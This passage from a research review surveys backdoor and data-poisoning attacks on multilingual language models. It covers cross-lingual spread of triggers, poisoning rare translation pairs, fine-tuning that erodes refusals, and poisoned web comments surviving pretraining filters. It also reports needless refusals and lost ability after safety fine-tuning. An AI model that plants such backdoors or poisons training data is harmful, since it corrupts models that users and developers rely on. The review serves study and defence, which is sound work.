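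| Poisoned language | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52%, 51%, 54% | 2%, 69%, 71% | 99%, 99%, 72% |
| German | 98%, 94%, 95% | 35%, 60%, 97% | 96%, 100%, 96% |
| Spanish | 52%, 63%, 52% | 45%, 32%, 79% | 95%, 100%, 89% |
| Italian | 58%, 60%, 66% | 25%, 56%, 84% | 100%, 99%, 88% |
| Portuguese | 92%, 94%, 92% | 24%, 54%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Hindi | 87%, 87%, 88% | 7%, 64%, 98% | 87%, 87%, 91% |

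Success did not rise consistently with a language's rarity. English had the lowest average over the nine runs (63%), as the poisoning claim predicts, but German had the highest (86%) even though it is the second most common of the six languages on the web. Hindi, the rarest, averaged 77%, below both German and Portuguese (84%).

The results are also noisy. Adding poison sometimes made the attack weaker. For example, the attack's success rate on Gemma in English fell from 99% to 72%. The runs may have differed in ways other than the poison. Gemma classified only 65% of clean English sentences correctly after training without poison, but 86% after training with 800 poisoned English examples. Beniwal and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes, both of which had large effects in earlier backdoor experiments.

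The six languages had equal amounts of training data (about 4,000 sentences each, judging by the reported poison rates), so Hindi was rare only in pretraining. The experiment therefore tests whether a language scarce in pretraining is easier to poison later, but not what happens when the poisoned dataset has few clean examples in that language.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, also found no sign that rare languages were easier to poison. They fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual model, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages and poisoned 1,000 of the examples in one language. A backdoor that produced a fixed hateful message succeeded more than 99% of the time in whichever language they poisoned, including five that were absent from BLOOM's pretraining data. But with this much poison, the success rate was close to the maximum in every language, so the experiment would not have revealed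 a difference that exists at smaller amounts.

### Spread from the poisoned language

Beniwal and colleagues also tested each trigger in the five languages they had not poisoned. Their averages for cross-lingual transfer include the poisoned language itself. With 800 poisoned examples, leaving it out lowers the average from 71.6% to 66.4% for Gemma, from 18.4% to 10.9% for Llama, and from 13.5% to 1.2% for Aya, whose backdoors hardly spread to other languages.

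In Gemma, the trigger worked on 93% of Hindi sentences after the researchers poisoned English with 800 examples, but on fewer than 2% of sentences in any other language after they poisoned Hindi. The English backdoor did not spread when they used 1,000 examples, which is hard to explain except by differences between training runs.

The spelling of the trigger also seems to matter. In a second set of results, the trigger was in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The rates for the other five languages are identical to those in the first set, so the researchers probably changed only the Hindi sentences. In Gemma, the English backdoor then worked on under 1% of Hindi sentences instead of 93%. This contradicts the paper's statement that the two spellings give almost the same success rates. Much of the apparent transfer between languages may have come from reusing the same string.

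### A rare language pair as a way in

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt a widely used language pair by poisoning one that few people check. Their model translated between English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil. Its training data had 54 million sentence pairs for Indonesian and English but only 430,000 for Malay and Javanese. They poisoned only the Malay-to-Javanese data, so that a trigger word would produce a wrong or insulting word in the output.

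The poison made up less than 0.01% of the 98.8 million training pairs, but at least 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese ones. The most effective of three kinds of poison changed about 20% of the Indonesian-to-English translations that contained a trigger. It consisted of Indonesian and English sentences mislabelled as Malay and Javanese, so to some extent the attack poisoned the common Indonesian–English pair directly. Filtering out the sentences least likely to be in the stated language removed about half of this poison. The other two kinds used mostly genuine Malay and Javanese text. They succeeded 13% to 14% of the time, and most of that poison passed the filter.

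The attack was weaker in translation directions that had less in common with the poisoned one. The table shows success rates averaged over five types of trigger, from a later test with four times as much poison.

| Direction | Shared with the poisoned direction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese | Both languages | 66% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | Target language | 37% |
| Malay to English | Source language | 26% |
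| Malay to Indonesian | Source language | 21% |
| Indonesian to English | Neither | 9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread between languages to how the model chooses a translation, which depends on the source word, the surrounding context and a tag that identifies the language. With enough poisoned training data, the model can learn to rely on the source word and ignore the tag, so the same word triggers the wrong translation in another language.

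An attack on Tamil-to-Javanese translation supports this explanation. The triggers were in Tamil script, which the other five languages do not use. They worked about 90% of the time from Tamil to Javanese and about 62% of the time from Tamil to English or Indonesian, but never from English to Indonesian.

Clean text may also have limited the spread of the poisoning. In Indonesian-to-English translation, nouns found only in Indonesian worked as triggers 32% of the time, compared with 19% for nouns shared with Malay. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared nouns appeared in more clean examples across the whole dataset. But nonsense words, which should have appeared in almost none, worked only 10% of the time.

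These results do not show that the rare language pair needed less poison, because the researchers did not test the same amount placed directly in the Indonesian–English data. They did find an advantage in avoiding detection. A common filter scores how well two sentences match in meaning, and inserting random words sometimes raised the scores of Malay–Javanese sentence pairs but did not raise those of Indonesian–English pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is not a truly low-resource language pair.

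### From 99% transfer to none

He et al. report much wider spread in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples in one language, 20% of them poisoned, to make it refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger sentence. When the poisoned language was French or Chinese, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on average across 26 languages. Yoruba had the lowest rates, at 96% and 89% respectively.

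In that test, however, the request and the trigger were always in French or Chinese, and only the language of the answer changed. The result shows that GPT-4o could produce the planted refusal in 26 languages, but it leaves open whether requests written in all of those languages could trigger it.

A separate test is better evidence of transfer between languages. The researchers translated both the requests and the trigger, and the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time across 12 languages. Paraphrasing the trigger hardly reduced the attack's success, so GPT-4o seems to have learned to respond to the trigger's meaning. But the backdoor in Gemma apparently depended on the trigger's exact spelling.

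Transfer between languages was less even in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers poisoned Thai, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time in the other languages, but when they poisoned European languages, it succeeded an average of 66% of the time in Thai. In GPT-4o these rates rose to 95% and 99%. He et al. conclude that better multilingual ability makes a model more vulnerable to attacks that spread from one language to others.

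Researchers poisoned BLOOM's Spanish and Indonesian training data so that a trigger would make the model mention a defunct airline. The trigger worked 97% to 100% of the time in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese. It worked at most 2% of the time in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, the five languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining. Their absence from pretraining seems to have protected them from this backdoor, but another, which produced refusals in English, worked 82% of the time in Russian and 60% in German.

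In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated a simplified version of the attack on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned either English or Chinese, made the poison in two ways, and tested each model in the two languages left clean. The attack's success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations.

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because some of the backdoors barely worked in the language researchers planted them in. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, backdoors planted in English worked at most 1% of the time in English, so there was almost nothing to transfer. Backdoors planted in Chinese worked much better in Chinese, so their lack of transfer is stronger evidence.

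The table compares the studies of fine-tuned language models. Its last column leaves out the poisoned languages where the published results allow it.

| Study | Model | Poisoned examples | Average success in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | About 99% |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 800 | 66% |
| He and colleagues | BLOOM 7.1B | 2,000 (in two languages) | 50% |
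| Beniwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 800 | 11% |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Aya Expanse 8B | 800 | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 1B and 3B, Qwen 4B | 200 | 0% |

Li and colleagues think the poisoning did not transfer because their models had limited multilingual ability. That is plausible, but they also used a fifth as many poisoned examples per language as He and colleagues and did not test larger amounts. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data, at least for English backdoors, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

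Small model size alone is unlikely to be the reason. A backdoor that produced refusals in the user's language succeeded an average of 57% of the time across the 12 languages in the largest BLOOM model, almost twice the rate in a version with 560 million parameters. The two poisoned languages could account for at most 17 points of either average, so the backdoor must have spread to other languages even in the small model.

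Multilingual ability also doesn't fully explain how far backdoors spread between languages. Aya's developers built it specifically to handle many languages, yet its backdoors spread much less than Gemma's under the same attack. The fine-tuning data may also matter. GPT-4o was fine-tuned only on examples in the poisoned language, while the other models also trained on clean examples in the languages used to test transfer, which may have helped prevent the backdoor from spreading to those languages.

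### Losing safety without a trigger

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals everywhere, with no trigger. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that this can happen when a developer teaches a safety-trained model a new or invented language using only harmless data. Lemofouet and colleagues warn that adapting models to African languages could reduce their safety in the same way. If so, a developer trying to serve speakers of a rare language could weaken the model's refusals by accident.

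Harmless data do not always have this effect, and rare languages are not always the worst. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages, including Irish, Tagalog and Hindi. They fine-tuned small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on one language at a time, then tested them with 440 harmful requests in both English and the fine-tuning language.

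The largest increase came from Portuguese, a common language. After fine-tuning on it, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, fine-tuning on every language except Irish sharply raised compliance. The smallest Qwen complied with harmful requests less often after fine-tuning on any language but Chinese. However, it also answered ordinary requests less often, so the apparent improvement may reflect general damage to the model.

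English tests missed some of these changes. After fine-tuning on other languages, the larger Gemma generally complied less in English but more in those languages. However, the models already supported all nine languages in the study, so Hawkins and colleagues did not repeat the case in which a model is taught a new language.

Fine-tuning can also cause this kind of damage without a new language. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, deliberately overtraining on ten harmless questions and answers cut a small Llama model's refusal rate from 74% to 6%, and a small Qwen model's from 100% to 22%. Fine-tuning itself may therefore cause some of the loss of safety that follows training on a rare language.

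### Safety loss that crosses languages

Fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one language can also make it harmful in others. In an early example, *Shadow Alignment* (2023) fine-tuned chat models on harmful English data. The rate of harmful answers rose from 19% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 92.5% in French.

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on 100 harmful examples in one language, then tested them in nine languages, including Bengali and Tagalog. Harmful answers increased substantially in all nine, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary multilingual questions.

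To find out which parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each one a score:

importance = |(value after fine-tuning − value before) × slope|

The slope measures how quickly a small change in that parameter alters the original model's error in predicting a harmful answer. They calculated the score for many harmful examples and averaged the results. A parameter that moved by 0.01 and has a slope of 5 scores 0.05, so it matters more than one that moved by 0.04 but has a slope of 0.5, which scores 0.02.

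The researchers then copied the fine-tuned values of the top-scoring 20% of parameters into the original model. The resulting model gave harmful answers about as often as the fully fine-tuned one. The top-scoring parameters also overlapped between languages, which Poppi and colleagues take as evidence that models store safety information in a form that does not depend on language.

Changing the selected 20% of parameters is enough to break safety, but this does not mean that safety depends on a small, fixed set of them. In Llama, 20% is about 1.6 billion parameters, a much larger share than the shared safety neurons that other researchers identified. Freezing the safety-related parameters also failed to prevent the attack, because fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour through other parameters.

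### Do weak refusals and easy poisoning share a cause?

If models use many of the same mechanisms to refuse in every language, both safety training and damage to it should spread from one language to others. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that languages sharing more safety-related pathways with high-resource languages were safer to begin with, but lost more safety when the researchers disabled those pathways.

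Oppong and colleagues found that Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili have only weak connections to English safety representations. This seems to conflict with Poppi and colleagues' view that safety information is independent of language, but Poppi's team tested none of those four languages. Weak connections could leave a rare language with weak refusals and also make it less exposed to damage done in other languages. Such damage also has less effect in a language where the model already complies with most harmful requests.

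Weak connections might also explain why backdoors planted in Hindi and Thai spread so little to other languages in Gemma and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they would not make a rare language easier to poison. That would need a separate cause, such as a shortage of clean text to counteract the poisoned text.

Results for GPT-4o are consistent with this account. The model refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and backdoors planted in one language worked in nearly all the others.

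## Giving rare languages more weight in training

A developer who wants a model to handle a rare language better can collect more text in that language or show the model the existing text more often. The second option, upsampling, needs no new text, but it also repeats any poisoned documents. Making a model more fluent in a language doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests in that language, so researchers have looked for ways to extend safety training to rare languages directly.

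### Sampling by a power of size

Suppose language *i* has *n*ᵢ documents. A common rule is to draw from it with probability

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + …)

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, each language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 all languages get the same share.

If one language has 1,000,000 documents and another has 1,000, the formula at α = 0.5 weights them by the square roots of these numbers, 1,000 and about 31.6. The small language's share is then 31.6 / 1,031.6, or 3.1%, compared with 0.1% in the original data. If the total number of draws stays at 1,001,000, about 30,700 of them go to the small language, so each of its documents appears about 31 times in training. The large language loses only about 3% of its draws.

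| α | Small language's share of draws | Times the model sees each of its documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 |

Many papers write the exponent as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of how to split South-East Asian languages into tokens, used a mild temperature of 1.21, or an exponent of about 0.83. This lowered English from 94.3% of the data to 89.7% and nearly doubled the combined share of the other languages, from 5.7% to 10.3%.

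### Does repeated poison count as more poison?

Suppose ten of the small language's 1,000 documents are poisoned. At α = 0.5, the model would train on poisoned documents about 307 times. If each repeat had the same effect as a new document, this would exceed the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This is an inference from the sampling formula, and the poisoning experiments described so far did not test it.

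The inference matters most for a backdoor whose trigger appears in no honest text. For a false claim that has to outweigh honest documents in the same language, upsampling gives the attacker no obvious advantage, because it repeats those documents just as often and the poison stays at 1% of that language's data. But if the model combines what it reads about a subject in the rare language and English, each poisoned document would count about 32 times as much relative to an English one as it did before upsampling.

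The experiments by Souly and colleagues do not show whether repeating a poisoned document has the same effect as adding a new one. Their poisoned pretraining documents were all different, and their fine-tuning made a single pass through the data. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, repetition would probably help the poisoning, since each repeat can contribute to another update.

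The closest evidence comes from ordinary text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth. If a model sees *D* tokens drawn from only *U* different ones, and *D* is larger than *U*, the effective amount is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With λ = 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, 31 passes through a text are worth about 10.5 times as much as one pass, and no number of passes is worth more than 11. If the same formula applied to poison, ten documents seen 31 times each would count like about 105 different documents. That is close to the 100 documents with which Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed.

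But the formula describes how well a model predicts ordinary text, and repetition could affect a backdoor differently. A model might memorize ten poisoned passages without learning that the trigger has the same effect in other text. Or the link between trigger and response might be so simple that every repeat strengthens it. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on 300 different poisoned documents and another on ten repeated 30 times each.

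Capping repetition would limit the risk in either case. The sampling method UniMax makes up to a fixed number of passes over each small language's data and divides the rest of the token budget evenly among the other languages. With a cap of four passes, the model would see the ten poisoned documents at most 40 times in total.

### What rebalancing costs

Rare languages benefit from upsampling. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, found that error rates in low-resource languages fell as upsampling increased. Results for these languages were best when all languages had equal weight and by far the worst when each was weighted by its natural share of the data.

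Improving a model's performance in rare languages this way makes it worse in common ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared exponents of about 0.7 and 0.3. The lower exponent reduced perplexity in the low-resource group from 3.55 to 3.22, but raised it for all the high-resource languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. UniMax also made the model substantially worse in high-resource languages. The developers cared more about those languages, so they decided not to upsample the rare ones.

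Giving rare languages more weight makes a model worse at common ones, partly because the common languages are sampled less often and partly because of interference, where learning one language makes a model worse at another. Longpre and colleagues measured interference by comparing a model trained only on language B with one trained half on A and half on B. They gave the pair a score of zero if the mixed model needed exactly twice as many tokens to predict B equally well, since half of its tokens were in A. The score is positive if A helped and negative if it interfered. The average was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language.

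A larger model can offset interference. The researchers modelled the prediction error for each language as

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^a + B·K^ψ / D^b

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens in each language, and the other letters are fitted constants. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that more languages compete for the model's capacity. The negative ψ means that they also help one another slightly, so each needs less text of its own.

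According to this fit, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep performance the same with a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computing power, because the computing power needed grows with both model size and the amount of text.

This estimate is too optimistic for truly rare languages. It assumes that the developer samples every language equally, and it doesn't account for repetition. Many rare languages have too little text to be sampled equally without repeating it. The researchers already saw diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili after many passes through the same data. In their formula, the effective amount of repeated text has a ceiling, so the error caused by too little text remains however many parameters the developer adds.

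Upsampling also repeats bad text. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), going from 25 to 400 languages with temperature sampling raised the prediction error by up to about 0.1. If the error is in nats, the usual unit, perplexity rose by up to about 10%. The paper attributes the increase largely to limited model capacity and to noise in the data for very rare languages, which upsampling amplifies, rather than to the number of languages.

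None of these experiments measured refusals.

### Safety data in more languages

The simplest way to extend safety training is to add harmful requests and refusals in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to prefer one answer over another and compared four language mixtures: 12 languages in equal shares, six high-resource languages, English only, and a mixture without English. According to *Safety Kernel*, the study found that multilingual data spread refusals more broadly than English data. But the 12-language set had 34,668 examples and the English set only 2,889, so the benefit may partly come from more data.

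English safety data can help in rare languages too, depending on the model. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned two models on 2,000 English safety examples and tested them in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Llama 3.1 8B's average unsafe rate fell from 46.0% to 24.2%, and its Swahili rate fell from 55.9% to 33.4%. Qwen3 8B's average barely changed, from 41.4% to 41.3%, although its English rate fell from 21.9% to 1.9%. This fits the conclusion of *Who Bridges Safety?* that safety data in high-resource languages contain useful knowledge that does not reliably carry over to other languages.

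Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, used a stronger form of safety training on Llama 2 7B, training it to refuse while disturbing its activations to push it towards a harmful answer. When they did this in English only, the attack success rate rose in English, Spanish and Mandarin but fell in Korean, Arabic, Greek and Vietnamese. Training in six languages worked better. The best version lowered the average attack success rate across nine languages from 4.1% to 1.0%, and the rate fell in all three languages left out of training. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same or rose slightly.

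The starting rates were below 6%, so there was little room for improvement. The results for the rarest languages are almost uninformative, because the original model's rates in Swahili and Amharic were only about 0.5% and the automatic judge was inaccurate in both.

Translation quality seems to matter for this kind of training. Between rounds of safety training, Dunca and colleagues trained the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its abilities. Translated conversations gave worse safety results than English ones in most of the languages. They suspect this happened because their free translation system often produced nonsense in low- and medium-resource languages.

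Templates are another way to produce large amounts of safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used them to build a multilingual dataset and fine-tuned open models on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instructions. Attacks succeeded far less often across model families, and the drop was almost as large in languages missing from the training set.

### When ordinary fine-tuning misses Swahili

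Safety training in some languages does not always make a model safer in others. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (May 2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe answers to requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail in ten languages. Qwen3 8B's average attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 17.1%, and its rate in Bengali fell from 22.2% to 8.9%. But in two languages left out of the fine-tuning, the rate rose. It went from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese and from 94.9% to 96.2% in Swahili, where the difference was four requests out of 315.

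The 95% figure for Swahili includes garbled and irrelevant replies, which Qin and colleagues counted as successful attacks. In one of their examples, the original model mistook a request about sexual exploitation for a question about wedding payments, then repeated a Swahili phrase over and over. Their results do not separate garbled replies from harmful ones for the original or the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much of the 95% was a safety failure.

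Self-distillation is an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning in which a model learns from its own behaviour under better conditions. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives a harmful request only in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then makes the student's next-word probabilities more like the teacher's. The teacher supplies the refusals, so the developer needs translated requests but doesn't have to write refusals.

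Some words in a refusal matter more than others, so the method gives each token the weight

w = (1 − H / log K) × (1 − s)

before rescaling. *H* is the entropy of the teacher's *K* most likely next tokens, which is zero when the teacher is certain and log *K* when all of them are equally likely. The other quantity, *s*, is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. Suppose the first factor is 0.9. If the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 20%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 90%, the weight is only 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on places where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees.

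Self-distillation reduced Qwen3 8B's average to 10.0% in the version where the student writes the practice answers. Its Swahili rate was still 67.6%, but garbled or irrelevant replies accounted for 61.0 points of that and unsafe replies for only 6.7. The model often identified the harm in its English reasoning but then failed to write a usable answer in Swahili. Training such a model on more ordinary Swahili text may help more than training it on more refusals.

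Llama 3 8B is a better test of whether safety carried over, because Qin and colleagues report that garbled replies were negligible outside the Qwen models. Its Swahili rate fell from 69.5% to 50.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 4.1% after self-distillation, although neither method used Swahili training data.

Most of the improvement came from the teacher's extra information, not the token weights. Llama's average was only 3.3% without the weights, compared with 2.0% with them. When the teacher received the English request but no instruction to reason in English, the average was 7.0%. When it received a ready-made refusal instead of either, the average was 11.6% and the model lost much of its general knowledge.

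One pass of self-distillation takes about three hours on one processor for Qwen3 8B, compared with 1.1 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. But when Qin and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes, self-distillation did better, averaging 11.0% against 18.3% (lower is better). Self-distillation depends on accurate translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English.

### Changing selected parts of a model

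If a model already represents the harm in a request but fails to act on it, a developer could train the model to use that representation. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where activations depend least on language. They measured how tightly each layer's activations cluster by meaning and by language, and chose the layer where clustering by meaning most exceeds clustering by language. Requests cluster by language in the early and late layers, but in the middle layers a Swahili request lies closer to its English translation than to other Swahili requests.

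They then trained a classifier at that layer to recognize harmful requests, using English, Chinese and Korean examples. The classifier has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model. Finally, they trained the whole model to use the classifier's output when it answers.

For Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the Swahili rate on MultiJail from 56% to 13%. Six other training methods using the same three languages left it between 44% and 57%. On a translated version of HarmBench, the rate fell from 86% to 25%, which still left a substantial gap.

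How well the method works depends on how well the model understands the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test and then levelled off. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve closely to these results, but a few models from one family are not much evidence for a general law. If the relationship holds, the method should help least in very rare languages such as Guaraní.

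*Safety Kernel* trains only the neurons that affect safety in several languages. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average rate on MultiJail across English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali from 29.4% to 4.4%. The Bengali rate fell from 65.7% to 11.4%, compared with 22.9% under a standard preference-training method. The method of Zhang, Xie and colleagues, which looks for neurons shared with English, did about as well on Llama, with an average of 4.4% and a Bengali rate of 10.0%. Not assuming that English is central therefore made little difference for Llama, though *Safety Kernel* did better on Gemma 2 9B.

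Layer swapping needs no joint training. Shin and Hwang fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions in a rare language and another on English safety data, then combined the two copies layer by layer. For each layer, they calculated its share of each copy's total change from the original model. If that share was clearly larger in one copy, they used that copy's version of the layer. Otherwise they averaged the two versions.

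Training on ordinary instructions in the rare languages had raised the first Llama copy's average unsafe rate from 46.0% to 53.9%. Swapping lowered it to 31.4%, compared with 38.7% for a model trained on both datasets mixed together. English safety training alone gave the lowest rate, 24.2%. Swapping is therefore useful mainly to a developer who also needs the extra language training, since the model produced by swapping did about as well as the first copy on general tests. Swapping did not make Qwen3 8B safer in Swahili.

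The table shows results on MultiJail before and after each treatment. The averages cover ten languages in the first two studies and four in the third.

| Treatment | Model | Average rate | Swahili rate | Score on a multilingual knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (Qin and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 21.7% to 17.1% | 94.9% to 96.2% | 64.7 to 59.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (Qin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 21.2% to 8.5% | 69.5% to 50.8% | 48.2 to 17.7 |
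| Self-distillation (Qin and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 21.7% to 10.0% | 94.9% to 67.6% | 64.7 to 66.8 |
| Self-distillation (Qin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 21.2% to 2.0% | 69.5% to 4.1% | 48.2 to 48.2 |
| Language-neutral layer (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% to 2.5% | 56% to 13% | 48.8 to 58.3 |
| Language-neutral layer (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0% to 1.7% | 46% to 8% | 48.5 to 50.0 |
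| Layer swapping (Shin and Hwang) | Qwen3 8B | 41.4% to 38.1% | 72.9% to 74.3% | Close to the language-trained copy |
| Layer swapping (Shin and Hwang) | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% to 31.4% | 55.9% to 48.8% | Close to the language-trained copy |

Comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. For the untreated Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili, Qin and colleagues report a rate of 99% and Yang and colleagues report 56%, probably in part because the two studies treated garbled replies differently. Shin and Hwang used two judges for the untreated Qwen3 8B in Swahili and got a rate of 72.9% with one and 27.2% with the other.

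### Lost abilities and needless refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama 3 8B safer in Qin and colleagues' tests, but it also made the model do much worse on the knowledge test. Its score fell from 48.2 to 17.7, although guessing on four-choice questions should give about 25. In French it fell to 5. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often gave no valid answer. It may have been refusing ordinary questions or have lost the ability to follow the test's format. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned it only on safe answers to prompts in a safety dataset, without the general instructions that *How I Aligned Your Model* mixed in, so the damage is not typical of every form of fine-tuning.

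A good score on a knowledge test doesn't rule out overcaution, because these tests contain few questions that sound dangerous. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, fine-tuning raised needless refusals only slightly in the model Apertus but substantially in Olmo, which had refused very few harmless requests beforehand. A second training stage, using preferred and rejected answers from the model itself, then lowered needless refusals and kept the success rate of attacks low. General ability fell somewhat, mostly in mathematics.

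In *Who Bridges Safety?*, training that targets shared safety pathways had a milder effect. Refusal rates stayed close to the original model's on ordinary multilingual tasks and on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

Even tests built to measure needless refusals can count a justified refusal as needless. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that its AI judge classified about 20% of the requests in OR-Bench, another set of supposedly harmless requests, as harmful. A model that answered every request would get a perfect score, even though it should have refused some of them.

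## Filtering and diluting poison when honest data are sparse

Upsampling a rare language repeats any poison in it, so a developer would want to remove the poison first. Web filters discard most of what crawlers collect, including much poisoned text. But they often discard honest text from rare regions too, which leaves less of it to dilute whatever poison gets through. Adding clean text instead is not always safe, because some kinds can make a backdoor stronger.

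### From a web page to the training data

A web page passes through several programs before a model trains on it. A crawler downloads it, and an extraction tool separates the text from menus and code. Filters then discard documents that look like spam, are in the wrong language or seem badly written.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an attacker's text would survive all of this. Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, considers an attacker who leaves comments on other people's web pages. The researchers inserted the comments into stored copies of pages, so they did not touch any live site. They multiplied three probabilities:

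P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page survives filtering)

The table splits the last probability into three filters, taken from the pipeline behind the open dataset Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
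| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, and an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 through. The filters apply to whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends largely on the rest of the page. This may be why repeatedly rewording the comments did not significantly improve their chances.

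The 0.13% estimate may be too high. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. The 0.13% figure also comes from a single filtering pipeline, and other developers may filter differently.

Graf and colleagues chose 250 as a target because that many documents were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant their backdoor. But those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments would contain only a few percent as much poisoned text.

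Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In a test of this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents. Gibberish survived in about 1%, and the trigger of a jailbreak backdoor in 7%. Rewriting therefore seems to defend much better against artificial triggers than against false claims in ordinary language.

### What the comments do to a model

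To measure the effect of poison that gets through, Graf and colleagues mixed it directly into the pretraining data of small models. The poison favoured one well-known rival over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions and safety examples that contained no poison. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the attacker's choice than a clean model of the same size did.

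| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | After | 0.1% poison, before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the higher poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Each score comes from only 60 test comparisons, 20 for each of three pairs of rivals, so differences of a point or two mean little. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter model is very small by current standards.

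At the lower rate, the poison affected the larger models more than the smaller ones before tuning. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same poison rate gave the largest model 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. This fits the evidence that the poison count matters more than the poison rate.

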